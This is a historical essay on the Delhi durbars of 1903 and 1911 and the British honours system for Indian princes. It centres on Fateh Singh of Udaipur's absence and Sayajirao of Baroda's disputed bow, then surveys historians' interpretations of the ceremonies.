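Fateh Singh, Maharana of Udaipur, had even more reason than Sayajirao to dislike the invitation. His house claimed precedence over every other in India and took pride in having resisted the Mughals. Those who opposed his going argued that Udaipur's treaty of 1818 did not oblige him to attend. Curzon went to persuade him, and he eventually accepted on three conditions: first place among the ruling princes, exemption from the procession and a seat in keeping with his status. He received assurances on his rank, but these would have been hard to honour because the Nizam of Hyderabad also expected to come first.

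Some Rajput nobles thought no seat would be good enough. They met at a house in Jaipur and turned to Kesari Singh Barhath, a former adviser to Fateh Singh. Barhath was a Charan, one of the hereditary bards who traditionally told Rajput rulers their duty, and he wrote thirteen couplets in Dingal, a literary language of Rajasthan. Their title, *Chetavani ra Chungatya*, means roughly "The Pinches of Admonition".

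Barhath reminded the Maharana that his ancestors had given up their lands and wandered in the hills to keep their honour. He asked how the Maharana could let himself be driven along in a line of kings when those ancestors had driven imperial armies before them. Other rulers would find it easy to bow and hold out a nazr, he wrote, but the Maharana had never done so. Barhath also attacked British honours, writing that people called the Maharana the sun of the Hindus and would lower their eyes in shame if they saw a "star", the Star of India, on his chest. He ended by asking whether the fruit had ever tasted sweet to anyone sitting in the government's lap.

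The poem arrived after Fateh Singh had left Udaipur by special train, so a messenger handed it to him at a station on the way. Accounts differ about which one. Gopal Singh of Kharwa, one of the nobles behind the plan, later wrote that the Maharana said he would never have set out if he had read the verses at home, but that he would now think about the matter in Delhi.

He arrived on 31 December 1902, stayed in his camp, said he was ill and missed the ceremony the next day. He left Delhi on the evening of 3 January, although in a popular version of the story his train is already on its way home while his chair stands empty at the durbar.

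Amar Singh, a young Rajput who attended the durbar as a cadet, described in his diary what happened behind the scenes. He woke Sir Pratap Singh, the regent of Jodhpur, at midnight to tell him that Maharana Fateh Singh would not attend. Sir Pratap informed the viceroy's secretary and advised against any pressure or retaliation. He pointed out that the troops of all the princely states were in Delhi and sympathised with the Maharana. Curzon reluctantly accepted the situation. Other accounts add that the Maharaja of Alwar came to the camp in disguise and that Alwar and Jaipur offered relays of horses to get the Maharana home. The British had spent a century preventing Rajput rulers from acting together, but if these accounts are true, the durbar gave several of them an unusual chance to do so.

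The quarrel over precedence could explain his absence more simply than the poem does. He had made his attendance conditional on a particular seat before Barhath wrote the couplets, he still went on to Delhi after reading them, and the officials did not give him the seat. Most of the people who vouched for the poem's effect had commissioned it, carried it or admired its author. But the poem probably made it harder for him to accept a lesser seat, because he now knew what other Rajputs would say about him if he did.

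On either explanation, Fateh Singh stayed away to protect his rank, which he thought the ceremony would lower, although later writers have celebrated his absence as an act of national resistance. He asked the British for no new authority and may not have felt much need of it. Keen names him as one of the Rajputana rulers who moved gradually towards autocracy, with neither their nobles nor the government to restrain them.

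### Bowing to George V

The third durbar was the King's own idea. The Bioscope (2011), a website on early cinema, says that George V took the religious side of his position seriously and hoped his presence would calm sedition. He wanted to be crowned in India, but the Archbishop of Canterbury objected that a Christian consecration would offend Hindus and Muslims. Instead, the King wore a new crown, which cost the people of India £60,000. The Bioscope puts the cost of the ceremonies at £560,000, plus £207,000 for the troops. BFI's *Our King Emperor and Queen Empress Hold a Durbar in Delhi*, a note on one of the films, gives a total of over £1 million.

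In a proclamation of 22 March 1911, printed in The London Gazette, the King announced that he would hold the durbar on 12 December. He wished "to call to Our Presence" his governors and officers, along with the princes, chiefs and nobles of the states under his protection. At the two earlier assemblies the princes had dealt with a viceroy, whom the grandest of them considered at most an equal. The King, at least in principle, outranked them all. Lord Hardinge, the viceroy in 1911, gave up his official authority while the King was in India.

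The homage came early in the proceedings. The King and Queen sat on thrones under a canopy at one end of the arena, and the princes came up one at a time in order of precedence, with the Nizam first and the Gaekwar of Baroda second. Each had to bow and then walk backwards in front of his fellow princes, whereas in 1903 rulers had shaken the viceroy's hand. Accounts of the bowing differ. According to BBC's *Indian maharajah's daring act of anti-colonial dissent*, a prince had to bow three times to the King. Pillai writes that he had to bow separately to the King and the Queen and take seven steps backwards before returning to his place.

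The arrangement raised the old problem of where to place the Maharana of Udaipur. Keen found that the prospect of making obeisance after other rulers was a "bitter pill" for Fateh Singh, and that officials solved the problem by appointing him "Ruling Chief in Waiting", so that he would attend the King instead of joining the line. She writes that he took part in the ceremonies in that capacity, citing a letter of July 1911. The letter is good evidence for the plan, but it was written five months before the durbar, and other accounts say he met the King at a Delhi railway station and went straight home. A man later tried in a murder case testified that Barhath and Gopal Singh had acted again, preparing an anonymous letter that told the Maharana suicide would be better than bowing to a foreigner.

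The durbar also brought many honours. The King appointed additional members to the Order of the Indian Empire, another order of knighthood for service in India. He did so under a special statute, published in The Edinburgh Gazette (1911), that left the order's permanent size unchanged. The honours list in The London Gazette included men who worked for princes, among them Scindia's private secretary and the chief engineer of Mysore. The government struck 200 gold medals and gave half of them to ruling princes and the highest officials.

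### The capital and Bengal

After the homage, the King and Queen walked to a second pavilion for the formal proclamation, then returned to their thrones. The King then announced that the capital of India would move from Calcutta to Delhi and that the government would reverse the partition of Bengal, which Curzon had carried out in 1905. According to The Bioscope, officials had kept both decisions strictly secret for months, and the audience heard them in almost stunned silence before it began to cheer.

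The princes learned of the King's decisions only after they had bowed to him, and there is no sign that the government had consulted any of them. Codell calls the announcements surprises, and the secrecy makes it unlikely that more than a few people outside the government knew beforehand.

Both decisions concerned the government of British India, where the princes had never had authority, and the British did not consult most of their own community either. The European residents of Bengal were angry about losing the capital. Many Muslims felt betrayed too, because the partition had given them a province with a Muslim majority. A newspaper report in Papers Past linked their disapproval to the resignation of the Aga Khan, a leading Muslim public figure, as president of the Muslim League. But Lytton had once proposed a council of great chiefs to advise the viceroy on matters of this size, and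 Curzon had called the princes partners, yet in 1911 they learned of the decisions at the same time as everyone else.

The Bengalis who had influenced the decisions, by protesting against the partition and boycotting British goods such as Manchester cloth, were not in the line of homage. They had done more to change the map of India than the Nizam had by paying homage. Codell explains the move to Delhi as an attempt to get away from the growing militancy in Bengal. Surendranath Banerji, a Congress leader from Calcutta, was so pleased about the reversal of the partition that he proposed a Congress reception for the King.

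### What Sayajirao did

Hardinge had already decided that the Gaekwar was disloyal. In November 1911, a few weeks before the durbar, he sent London an indictment, which Pillai summarises. He accused Sayajirao of "pretensions to equality" with the British government, and of enlarging his own army while contributing no soldiers to the Imperial Service Troops, the units that princes kept for the empire's use. Hardinge also accused him of employing critics of British rule, supporting the Congress and meeting well-known revolutionaries in Vancouver, Paris and London. Seventeen of the 167 books that the government had banned came from Baroda, where police had found hundreds of copies of one of them under the title *Vegetable Medicines*.

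Hardinge wanted Sayajirao to condemn the revolutionaries in a statement the government had approved in advance, tighten Baroda's press law, put his police under a British officer and banish officials whom the British distrusted. If Sayajirao threatened to abdicate, Hardinge thought the government should let him. Sayajirao had complained to the previous viceroy, Lord Minto, that British control of the states had become stricter, when one would expect it to relax with time.

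So both men arrived in Delhi with a quarrel about power, and a good gesture of loyalty would have been prudent. What Sayajirao did when his turn came is famous, but hard to establish. The Taranaki Herald's *The Delhi Durbar* (1911) gave New Zealand readers the *Daily Mail* correspondent's version. The Otago Daily Times' *In Disgrace* (1912) describes the scene as cinema audiences saw it. Lilah Wingfield, an Anglo-Irish aristocrat in the crowd, kept a diary that her granddaughter used for a book, which the BBC quotes.

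| Account | The bow | How he left | His stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Daily Mail*, in Taranaki Herald | One | Turned his back, with a meaning smile | — |
| Newspaper quoted by Pillai | A perfunctory salute | Showed his back | Swinging it |
| Wingfield's granddaughter, in BBC | Cursory, from the waist | Stepped back, wheeled round and walked off | Twirling it |
| Film, in Otago Daily Times | One, perfunctory | Retreated a pace or two, turned and walked slowly away | Carrying it |
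| Pillai's own reconstruction | — | Turned too soon, in confusion | Not swinging it |

The accounts agree that he turned round too early but differ on the smile and the stick, the details that would show whether he meant it.

The film does not settle the question. The organisers had given permits to five British companies, and Gaumont's version has a title announcing how the Gaekwar paid homage. The Bioscope reports that the film historian Stephen Bottomore doubts whether the man on the screen is the Gaekwar. The surviving films show two princes in white turning their backs, one wearing a dark turban and the other a white one. A shot list by Cartwright, in *The Great Coronation Durbar 1911*, has a title naming the Gaekwar both before and after the Nizam appears, so the editors were not simply following the order of events.

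The films opened in London on 30 December, well after newspapers had reported what the Gaekwar had done. The Otago Daily Times reported that British audiences showed their disapproval of him whenever the scene appeared. They did not object in the same way to the other prince who turned his back, because no one had drawn their attention to him.

Pillai thinks it was a mistake. Sayajirao had missed a rehearsal, was upset that morning for personal reasons and lost his way in the ceremony. The Spectator (1911) reported his explanation that he had been overcome by confusion and had not noticed exactly what the Nizam did. Sayajirao came second, so he had nobody else to copy. He was frightened when he apologised, which makes his account poor evidence of what he had intended, but the missed rehearsal and the second prince on film both support it.

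His clothes are more likely to have been a deliberate gesture, because he had time to choose them. *The Times* complained that he wore everyday dress, without his state jewels or the sash and robes of his British orders. BFI's *Delhi Durbar*, a note on another of the films, explains that the organisers used the event to contrast British modernity with Indian tradition and told Europeans to wear contemporary styles. The princes were supposed to provide the splendour. Codell regards Sayajirao's plain dress, in 1911 as in 1902, as a form of political resistance. In the account that the BBC quotes, he arrived covered in the Baroda jewels and took them off just before he approached the King, which would make the gesture more pointed. Most likely, he dressed down on purpose but turned round by accident, and his clothes made the turn look deliberate.

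### How a bow became sedition

Historians still disagree about his intentions. The BBC quotes Anna Jackson of the Victoria and Albert Museum, who calls his conduct "a brave and symbolic act of resistance", and the historian Amar Farooqi, who considers it one of the strongest gestures of dissent by any prince. Nuckolls (1990), in *The Durbar Incident*, examines how people at the time made sense of it. He applies a theory of "political displacement", in which people who cannot resolve a problem in one political domain or idiom convert it into another where they can deal with it. He argues that this conversion made the Baroda incident interpretable, reduced the confusion and allowed people to act.

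The theory fits Hardinge's difficulty well. Officials had suspected Sayajirao of encouraging sedition for years, but he had given innocent explanations when they questioned him about his contacts. Deposing a prince was risky, as Malhar Rao's case had shown. A botched bow could be proved without informers or police raids, and an insult to the King was easy to understand. The suspicions of sedition, in turn, made the bow look political. *The Times* correspondent, as reported in the Taranaki Herald, went straight from describing the durbar to discussing the extremists who came from Baroda and the extremist newspapers that attacked every prince except the Gaekwar.

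His admirers read the gesture the same way but approved of it. Nationalist editors made him a hero for slighting the King. The British socialist Keir Hardie, quoted in Papers Past's *Coronation Durbar*, wrote that other rulers had learned to "grovel before the Throne", while the Gaekwar "kept erect". Such praise worked against Sayajirao because it confirmed the charge.

The Gaekwar of Baroda wrote to Hardinge as soon as he heard of the accusation. He blamed "nervousness and confusion in the presence of Their Majesties" and declared that Baroda owed everything to the British government. Hardinge gave the letter to *The Times*, which printed it alongside a list of the Gaekwar's offences. Another paper sneered at him as the "son of a small cultivator". Rice (1931), in *Life of Sayaji Rao III, Maharaja of Baroda*, answers such gossip by pointing out that he came from an obscure branch of the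 ruling family. Officials did not have him attend when the King left Delhi. *The Spectator* hoped that his "present humiliation" would remind him to avoid even the appearance of disloyalty.

The Gaekwar at first defended himself against the accusations. Dominion's *The Gaekwar of Baroda* (1911) carried his reply that *The Times* had greatly exaggerated his support for disloyal Indians and that the story about extremists in his household was "a gross perversion". Within a few months he was giving way. In March 1912, according to Papers Past's *Sedition in Baroda*, he issued an order saying that he had been painfully surprised to find sympathy with seditious writings in his state and would suppress it. He dismissed an employee who had recently seen the revolutionary Aurobindo Ghose, once a member of his staff. When he travelled abroad, he accepted the Resident's lists of people he must not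 meet, which Pillai thinks would have been unimaginable two years earlier.

In November 1911, before the durbar, Hardinge had demanded that Sayajirao condemn the revolutionaries and remove suspect officials. By the following spring he had obtained much of both. Pillai finds it ironic that Sayajirao had deliberately provoked the British for years without much harm, then suffered for an offence at the durbar that he had not intended.

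### What refusal cost

Sayajirao kept his throne, and in 1919 the government made him a Knight Grand Commander of the Order of the Indian Empire. He toured the United States again in 1933 and 1934 and met American officials there. The BBC's statement that the authorities mostly ostracised him until he died in 1939 therefore seems too strong. Segura-Garcia describes a ruler who was nearly deposed over his contacts with exiles and then withdrew into quieter politics. The British had used a lapse in ceremony to reduce his effective power by limiting his freedom to speak, travel, and choose his company and staff.

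Fateh Singh was treated much more leniently. He had skipped an entire durbar, which was surely a larger omission than Sayajirao's failure to take a few backward steps, yet officials invented a post for him at the next one. Illness gave both sides a way out, and because he stayed in his tent, there was no public act of defiance to photograph. He also had the support of other Rajput rulers, and Curzon had no file linking him to banned books. Sayajirao had no excuse ready, and Hardinge was already looking for a way to discipline him. The penalty for refusing a ceremony therefore depended a good deal on what the government already thought of the prince.

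Both cases caused trouble because the durbars served a political purpose. Neetha Rani (2015), in *Rituals of Empire*, argues that British rule rested on political ritual as well as force, and that the military reviews at all three durbars reminded the audience of that force. Through their homage, the princes showed the same audience that India's own rulers accepted British supremacy. Because officials had staged the homage for this purpose, they could hardly dismiss a prince's absence or turned back as mere bad manners. This gave the princes a little leverage, since they could withhold something the British wanted, but they could seldom use it safely.

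In 1874, during an argument about court ceremonial at Baroda, Lord Salisbury explained how he expected Britain to get on with the princes while it continued to reduce their power. "They care most about the show; we care most about the power," he wrote in a letter that Keen quotes. The description fits Fateh Singh fairly well, although he cared about his own show and would not trade it for a British one. It does not fit Sayajirao, who left his British insignia off and wanted to decide who worked for him and what people could print in Baroda. It does not quite fit Hardinge either, because although he sought power when he asked for control of the Baroda police in November, he also cared enough about show to be furious about a bow in December.

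## Honours as routine administration, 1914 to 1948

During the First World War the princes supplied the British with men and materials, and the government rewarded the greatest of them with higher rank. According to Geographic Insights, Scindia of Gwalior received a permanent salute of 21 guns in 1917, as did the Maharaja of Kashmir in 1921. The Nizam of Hyderabad became "His Exalted Highness". On Royal Ark's list for 1947, every other ruling prince with 11 guns or more was only a "Highness".

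In 1876 Lytton had wanted 21-gun salutes for the rulers of Kashmir, Gwalior and Indore. By 1947 Kashmir and Gwalior had them permanently, but Indore's ruler still had 19 guns, and 21 only inside his own state.

At the durbar of 1911 only Hyderabad, Baroda and Mysore were entitled to 21-gun salutes. Ten years later five states were, though their salutes were still ten guns short of the viceroy's. A new style for the Nizam had a practical use because his salute no longer set him so far apart. According to Geographic Insights, the war also brought him precedence over the other rulers, but he had already led the line of homage in 1911, so it can only have confirmed his place.

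Geographic Insights credits the two new salutes to the courage of the states' soldiers and the Nizam's style to his contributions, but it ties none of these honours to a specific number of troops or sum of money. They were plainly rewards for service, like the first Stars of India after the revolt of 1857, but nothing in its account suggests that a set number of soldiers earned a set number of guns.

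Besides rank, the princes gained from the war a firmer British policy of non-interference. Lord Minto, the viceroy, had announced at Udaipur in 1909 that the government would, with rare exceptions, stay out of the states' internal affairs. Jeffrey (1978), in *People, Princes and Paramount Power*, a collection of essays on the states, writes that a new political manual then allowed interference only where misrule violated "the elementary laws of civilization", and that the princes' support in the war reinforced this policy. Hardinge, who had spent the winter of 1911 disciplining the Gaekwar of Baroda, later called the princes "helpers and colleagues in the great task of imperial rule".

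The princes wanted the policy in writing. In 1919 their representatives and the government began discussing twenty-three points on which the states complained of unwarranted interference. The government's spokesman admitted that it had not always sought the rulers' consent to new doctrines. Ten years later, the Indian States Committee reported that the two sides had agreed on nine points and were still discussing others. In 1921 the Crown set up a consultative Chamber of Princes.

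The British kept to non-interference less reliably when the ruler was a child. In 1917 the governor-general reminded British officers running such states that administrative efficiency was not their main aim. Yet four years later, as Robert Stern notes in his chapter in Jeffrey's edited volume, a British-run administration in Jaipur began a decade of reforms that made the bureaucracy more efficient and sharply reduced the nobles' influence at the centre.

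### The Political Department's manual

Lytton had distributed honours with banners and Highland soldiers, but between the wars most princes' honours began with a letter from a political officer, who could look up the procedure in a handbook. McLeod (1994), in *The English Honours System in Princely India, 1925–1947*, traces official interest in honours back to 1893, when the government added a chapter on titles and ceremonial to its handbook because of "the great importance of these matters in Indian Political business".

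The Government of India's *Manual of Instructions to Officers of the Political Department* (1924) covers honours, salutes and ceremonial in the fourth of its twelve chapters. Chapter 3 covers telegraphs and telephones, and chapter 5 covers the tours and visits of ruling princes. The volume opens with extracts from the proclamations and speeches of Victoria, Edward VII and George V about India, followed by the instructions, with forms at the back.

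In the appendices, the form for recommending an Indian title comes just before a statement of the arms and ammunition imported into the states and a report on their military forces. The same officers therefore reported on rulers' weapons and recommended people for titles. Other appendices cover dress and the granting of mining leases, and about fifteen pages cover how civilians should wear medals and the insignia of the Star of India and the Indian Empire.

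The regulations on parade honours show how finely officials could grade respect. Troops lowered their colours for both the King and the viceroy, but the band played the whole national anthem for the King and only the first six bars for the viceroy. The princes' gun salutes changed too often for a printed book, so the Government of India referred its officers to a quarterly departmental list. The surviving copy of the manual has handwritten notes and printed corrections glued in throughout.

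In London, the India Office kept its own records on honours. The series now in the British Library has 265 items, including bundles found in the old India Office building in about 1967. From 1872 the India Office employed a Political Aide-de-Camp, who looked after visiting princes and supervised the education of Indian gentlemen's sons in England.

### How a ruler got a knighthood

McLeod's study examines this system in the Western India States Agency, which the government created in 1924. The agency contained forty-one states important enough for representation in the Chamber of Princes and almost four hundred tiny ones. The Resident submitted his first nomination for an honour in February 1925.

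From George V's accession in 1910, the government issued honours twice a year, at New Year and on the King's birthday in June. When George VI succeeded, officials kept the June date although he was born in December. Most of the letters that McLeod cites date from February and March or from August to October, a few months before each list. Until 1937 provincial governments were in charge of many states elsewhere in India, and they vetted nominations too.

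The correspondence for the New Year list of 1934 took less than three weeks. An officer named Tate wrote to the viceroy's private secretary on 26 August 1933. Officials in the Political Department wrote their notes in September, and one of them, Glancy, wrote to the private secretary on 14 September. Rulers had their own procedure, and in July 1927 the department had issued instructions for recommending them. But officials usually judged a ruler's relatives on the same basis as ordinary Indians.

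A ruler could be knighted because his state was important. McLeod could find no records explaining the awards to Palanpur in 1931, Nawanagar in 1935 and Bhavnagar in 1938, but he believes that all three recognised the states' importance and that the first two began in the Political Department. If so, the department did not always wait for a Resident to report a particular merit. Conduct could also matter; in a letter of October 1929, for example, a Resident brought up a dispute over pilgrimages.

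Charitable gifts probably helped princes win honours. In February 1939 officials corresponded about the Maharaja of Morvi's gift to the Anti-Tuberculosis Fund, and he received a second knighthood the same year. McLeod cites the letter as a parallel to evidence from Jaipur in Stern's history of that state, *The Cat and the Lion* (1988). The letter is in the file on honours, which suggests a connection, but the dates do not prove that the gift earned him the knighthood.

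McLeod's notes identify awards to nine rulers in western India. The table shows these awards alongside the permanent salutes in Royal Ark's list for August 1947.

| Ruler | Permanent guns, 1947 | Awards in McLeod's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Junagadh | 13 | Second knighthood, 1931 |
| Palanpur | 13 | Knighthood, 1931; third knighthood, 1932 |
| Nawanagar | 13 | Knighthoods, 1935 and 1939 |
| Bhavnagar | 13 | Knighthood, 1938 |
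| Dhrangadhra | 13 | Knighthood, 1947 |
| Morvi | 11 | Second knighthood, 1939 |
| Wankaner | 11 | Honour, 1936 |
| Palitana | 9 | Honour, 1939 |
| Jasdan | None | Honour, 1947 |

At least four of the nine had more than one knighthood. Several orders existed, each with more than one class, so officials could reward a ruler again without changing his gun salute.

The last three rulers in the table had asked for salutes or other distinctions before they received their honours. In August 1947 Palitana still had nine guns, too few to make its ruler a Highness, and Jasdan was not on the salute list. Officials preferred to award an order, probably because a knighthood ended with its holder, whereas extra guns for one ruler tended to set off demands from his equals.

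These three rulers can fairly be said to have been compensated for lacking a salute, but nobody had offered them a knighthood in exchange for the right to govern.

### What rulers thought of the honours

The princes generally valued these awards, but McLeod mentions a Maharana of Udaipur who thought the GCIE (Knight Grand Commander of the Order of the Indian Empire) was fit for lowly bureaucrats and not for princes.

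An honours list in The Edinburgh Gazette, apparently the one of 1931 that gave Junagadh his second knighthood, places princes and officials in the same order, with the princes ranked higher. The rulers of Dholpur and Junagadh come first. Steuart Pears of the Political Department is in the next class, and the secretary of the Commerce Department and an acting member of the Central Board of Revenue are a class below him. Canning had let Europeans into the Star of India to raise its value in Indian eyes, but the Maharana thought the company of officials lowered an order's value.

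He scorned the GCIE because he cared about rank. Udaipur's rulers claimed a standing much older than any British order, and a medal also open to revenue officials could lower it.

When a ruler of Udaipur had something the British wanted, he could also ask for more than a decoration. Stern describes a nineteenth-century Maharana who agreed to take part in a British-sponsored railway in return for the dismissal of his own pro-British chief minister, a powerful opponent at court. Both sides got what they wanted by bartering what Stern calls resources, meaning anything that people can use for their own purposes. A knighthood can also be a resource in this sense, but it could not have removed the minister.

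Stern's work on Jaipur suggests another possible use for rank. Jaipur's ruler and landed nobles were Rajputs, while many of its tenant farmers were Jats, a farming community of northern India, who were struggling for status with their landlords. Stern argues that these Jats drew self-respect from the existence of Jat princes in nearby states, including Bharatpur and Dholpur. The standing of Dholpur's ruler therefore mattered to people who were not his subjects. Stern's argument is about the existence of Jat princes, not their honours, but an honours list that put a Jat ruler above a British chief commissioner may have added to that self-respect.

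Rulers also continued to seek higher rank. The Indian States Committee found "a strong desire" among lower-graded states to move up, while others suggested restricting the Chamber of Princes to rulers with treaties and large powers. Most princes thought reclassifying the states would cause so much resentment that it was better not to try. The committee forwarded requests about salutes and titles to the Political Department, which already had a form for them.

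The Tribune's *Back of the book* (2007), a newspaper notice of McLeod's book on the western Indian states, summarises his argument that the princes mainly wanted to safeguard their sovereignty, while the British wanted to keep control. McLeod gives the honours system a central role in princely India but does not think awards were the rulers' main concern. He also describes conflicts over customs duties at the states' ports, disputed successions and the channels through which rulers could reach the government.

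### Berar: a title and a province

The Nizam of Hyderabad had been trying for most of a century to recover Berar, a cotton-growing region to the north that Dalhousie had taken over in 1853 to pay for troops. Salar Jung had failed to get it back in 1877. In 1902 Curzon turned the arrangement into a permanent lease at 2.5 million rupees a year, which left the Nizam sovereign in theory but the British in charge.

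The wartime title of "Exalted Highness" evidently did not persuade the next Nizam to drop the claim to Berar, and in the 1920s he asked for its return. Lord Reading refused in a letter of 27 March 1926, telling him that he could not negotiate as an equal. Reading added that the Nizam owed even his internal security to British protection, and that every ruler's sovereignty at home was subject to Britain's right to intervene. The letter's heading in the Indian States Committee's report still gives the Nizam his full style of "His Exalted Highness".

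Ten years later the British were more accommodating about everything except who governed the province. They were preparing an Indian federation and needed to settle Berar's position in it. Under an agreement of October 1936 they recognised the Nizam's sovereignty over Berar, allowed his flag to fly there beside the British one and gave his heir the title "Prince of Berar". The Nizam became "Nizam of Hyderabad and Berar", a style Royal Ark still lists for him in 1947. The British continued to administer Berar together with the neighbouring Central Provinces and to pay the Nizam rent for it.

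McLeod found that the honours system treated the new Prince of Berar as a special case. Heirs were not normally honoured in the way rulers were, but McLeod counts the prince's knighthood among the rulers' awards because it recognised his father's importance.

The Berar agreement of 1936 comes closer than any other dealing between the Crown and a prince to an exchange of territory for dignity. The Nizam had asked to govern Berar, but received a flag and two titles instead. He gave up no power in the agreement, because the British had already run the province for more than eighty years. It compensated him for that earlier loss, after the British had refused to reverse it.

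The Nizam of Hyderabad also received rent from Berar, but only the recognition was new. The rent mattered less to him than it would have to most rulers, because it equalled about 4 per cent of Hyderabad's revenue, which the Indian States Committee put at about 65 million rupees a year.

Recognition could have practical value. Salisbury had favoured the title "Prince of Arcot" as a way to end a territorial claim, whereas "Prince of Berar" publicised a claim that the British had just confirmed. If the British ever left India, the Nizam would have their signature on a document that called Berar his. He may also have enjoyed the flag for its own sake, but the settlement does not show that he would have preferred it to the province, since he was never offered that choice.

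### After the British left

The honours system kept operating almost until the end of British rule. The files McLeod used include a letter between two political officers dated 17 February 1947, three days before the British government announced that it would leave India by June 1948. The rulers of Dhrangadhra and Jasdan received their honours in 1947.

James Manor, in another chapter of the volume edited by Jeffrey, argues that the princes' fate was decided well before these last years. When power passed to India and Pakistan in August 1947, the states had to join one or the other, and the new governments had no reason to judge a ruler's claims by the size of his gun salute. Geographic Insights suggests that 21-gun status may have encouraged Hyderabad and Kashmir to consider independence. This is doubtful, because Baroda, Gwalior and Mysore had the same salute and joined India without a struggle.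 Hyderabad and Kashmir were also the two largest states, and their size gave their rulers a better reason to think they could manage alone.

A prince did not need a state to hold a gun salute. The British had given salutes to several "political pensioners", whose families had lost their territories long before. The Nawab of Murshidabad had 19 guns, the Prince of Arcot 15 and the Raja of Vizianagaram 13. On paper, the Prince of Arcot therefore outranked the rulers of Nawanagar and Bhavnagar, whose permanent salutes were smaller. All three kept their salutes until India abolished princely privileges in 1971.

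Princes' standing among their former subjects proved more useful than their standing with the British. William Richter's chapter in the same collection follows princes into democratic politics, where some of them won office. Turnout tended to be higher where a princely candidate took a larger share of the vote, which suggests that the extra voters had come out to support him. Five members of Sayajirao of Baroda's family had political careers, including a great-grandson who sat in parliament and served as Gujarat's health minister. As a minister he had the power to make decisions, and he owed his position to voters. Their respect for his family may have helped him, but probably few of them cared about the size of its gun salute.

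The new Indian government at first kept the scale of gun salutes. In 1948, according to Royal Ark, it raised the salutes of some rulers, although the details are incomplete, and gave all the nine-gun rulers the hereditary style of "Highness" that the British had withheld. Palitana's ruler thus became a Highness. The government was absorbing the princes' states at the time, and it still gave up little by granting a higher salute.

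In 1948, the year Indian troops took over Hyderabad, the government also moved the Maharana of Udaipur above the Nizam to the top of the list, the place Fateh Singh had demanded from Curzon. Fateh Singh had died eighteen years earlier, and his successor's state had by then become part of Rajasthan.

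## How historians have read the ceremonies, from 1983 to today

India abolished the princes' titles in 1971, and by the 1980s historians and anthropologists were studying the durbars as a form of politics. They have since argued about whether the British believed in the honours they gave out and how much the princes could do with them.

### Cohn: from a personal bond to a scale

Most later writers start from Cohn's 1983 chapter. He begins with a small, culturally British ruling group that controlled a quarter of a billion Indians and had shown in 1857–58 that it could do so by force. Over the next twenty years, he argues, the British developed a theory of authority to go with that force. They had come to India as outsiders, but in August 1858 they vested the sovereignty of India in their own monarch, which in their eyes made them insiders. They could then define how groups in Indian society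 ranked and how each related to its rulers.

The ceremonies made this theory visible. In a later book, which Codell quotes, Cohn explains that Indian courts treated authority as part of the ruler's body. A ruler who gave a man a robe passed some of that authority to him, and so gathered "a body of companions" as well as subordinates. The British kept the ceremony but replaced the robe with the insignia of the Star of India, which a prince's family had to return when he died, and a salute whose number of guns was set by an official table.

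At Lytton's Assemblage, Codell adds, the princes were the recipients in the ceremony, as their own subjects would have been in a durbar at home. A ruler had worn jewels to display his own authority, but once the British made finery compulsory on imperial occasions, wearing them marked his submission, and princes complained about the change. A bond between two people had become a rank on a scale the British controlled.

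The contrast is a little too neat. Codell mentions research showing that workshops produced many robes of honour almost as a factory would, and that the ruler had often never worn them. The British system also had a personal side. Queen Victoria wanted the princes to do homage to her, and Lytton handed each of them a banner as her own gift.

Cohn is more convincing on the obligations that came with a gift. A man who accepted a khilat could expect employment from the ruler who gave it. Lytton's "Councillors of the Empress" received a title, but the government never called them to a meeting.

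Cohn's theory of authority is also a British theory, and officials' belief that they had become insiders does not show that anyone else thought so. Pillai reports that in 1871 British officials were appalled to find Gwalior still minting coins in the name of a Mughal emperor, thirteen years after the British had exiled the last one. Sundaram quotes Cohn himself calling the Delhi durbar a "hyperbolic historical fantasy".

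### Dirks and the hollow crown

In *The Hollow Crown* (1987), Nicholas Dirks examined what British supremacy did to kingship in one small state in southern India, Pudukkottai. Its kings had once built political relationships by granting land, titles and emblems of honour. Recipients owed service in return, often in war.

Under British supremacy there were no more wars to fight, and officials gradually turned grants of land into something closer to private property. In Dirks's view, colonial rule left the raja his throne, court and festivals but took away their political function, because his gifts no longer raised an army or held a following together.

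Dirks gives the best-argued version of the idea that the princes had dignity without power. Keen's finding that authority moved from rulers to chief ministers and their departments supports him. Dirks's argument also explains a loss that a list of lost powers misses, because a king who could still grant land and titles had lost much of his power if the grants no longer obliged anyone to do anything.

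When the new Indian government wanted to merge Pudukkottai with the districts around it, its own officials noted that most of the raja's subjects were unwilling, according to Pillai. The local legislature demanded a plebiscite. The ruling family had not been especially popular and had been involved in scandals, so people seem to have been attached to the kingdom more than to the king. Their attachment gave him no means of stopping the merger, and to that extent Dirks is right. But Dirks describes what the crown could do, and it evidently still mattered to people after it had lost most of its power.

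His argument also travels badly to Hyderabad and the other large states, whose rulers still governed at home.

### Rajput kinsmen and the three assemblies

Haynes (1990), in *Rajput Ceremonial Interactions as a Mirror of a Dying Indian State System*, argues that the British, who were latecomers to the ceremonies of Rajputana, needed different skills to keep supremacy than to win it. He writes that they had to learn the rules of a political game Indians were already playing, then rewrite those rules so that they could follow the game and be virtually sure of winning it.

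One of Haynes's cases shows that, under the old rules, ceremony could follow kinship even where political authority followed territory. Kushalgarh lay inside the state of Banswara and was politically subordinate to it. But when a new chief succeeded at Kushalgarh, the ruler of Jhabua, a different state, performed the sword-binding ceremony that authorised him, because the two families were related. A British table that gave each ruler one superior and one number could not represent this arrangement. The government records Haynes cites on the case begin in August 1869, the month the British cut Banswara's salute.

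Haynes also disagrees with Thomas Metcalf, a historian of imperial architecture, about whom Rajput rulers were trying to impress. Metcalf had written about the buildings princes put up in Bikaner and Jaipur between 1860 and 1920. Haynes accuses him of seeing a "fawning desire to please the paramount power" in buildings that, for Haynes, were about the ruler's relations with his own kinsmen. Haynes adds that Rajput taste had often changed before and that a new style did not have to mean submission.

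This is Haynes's hostile summary of another scholar's work, and a palace could impress relatives and British Residents at the same time. But the principle explains the Ajmer durbar of 1870 better than any theory about British intentions, since Takht Singh of Jodhpur was competing there with other Rajput rulers. It also fits Fateh Singh's absence in 1903.

The British invented the three Delhi assemblies. In *Some Structural and Sequential Aspects of the British Imperial Assemblages at Delhi*, Trevithick (1990) follows the anthropologist Stanley Tambiah, who held that ritual is itself one of the ways in which people exercise power. He rejects the view, associated with the sociologist Émile Durkheim, that a ritual is a sign of agreement among the people in it, and also the view that ritual hides the real exercise of power.

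The Baroda incident of 1911 is a good case for Tambiah's view, because one bow at the durbar helped the viceroy get concessions he had failed to get by ordinary pressure.

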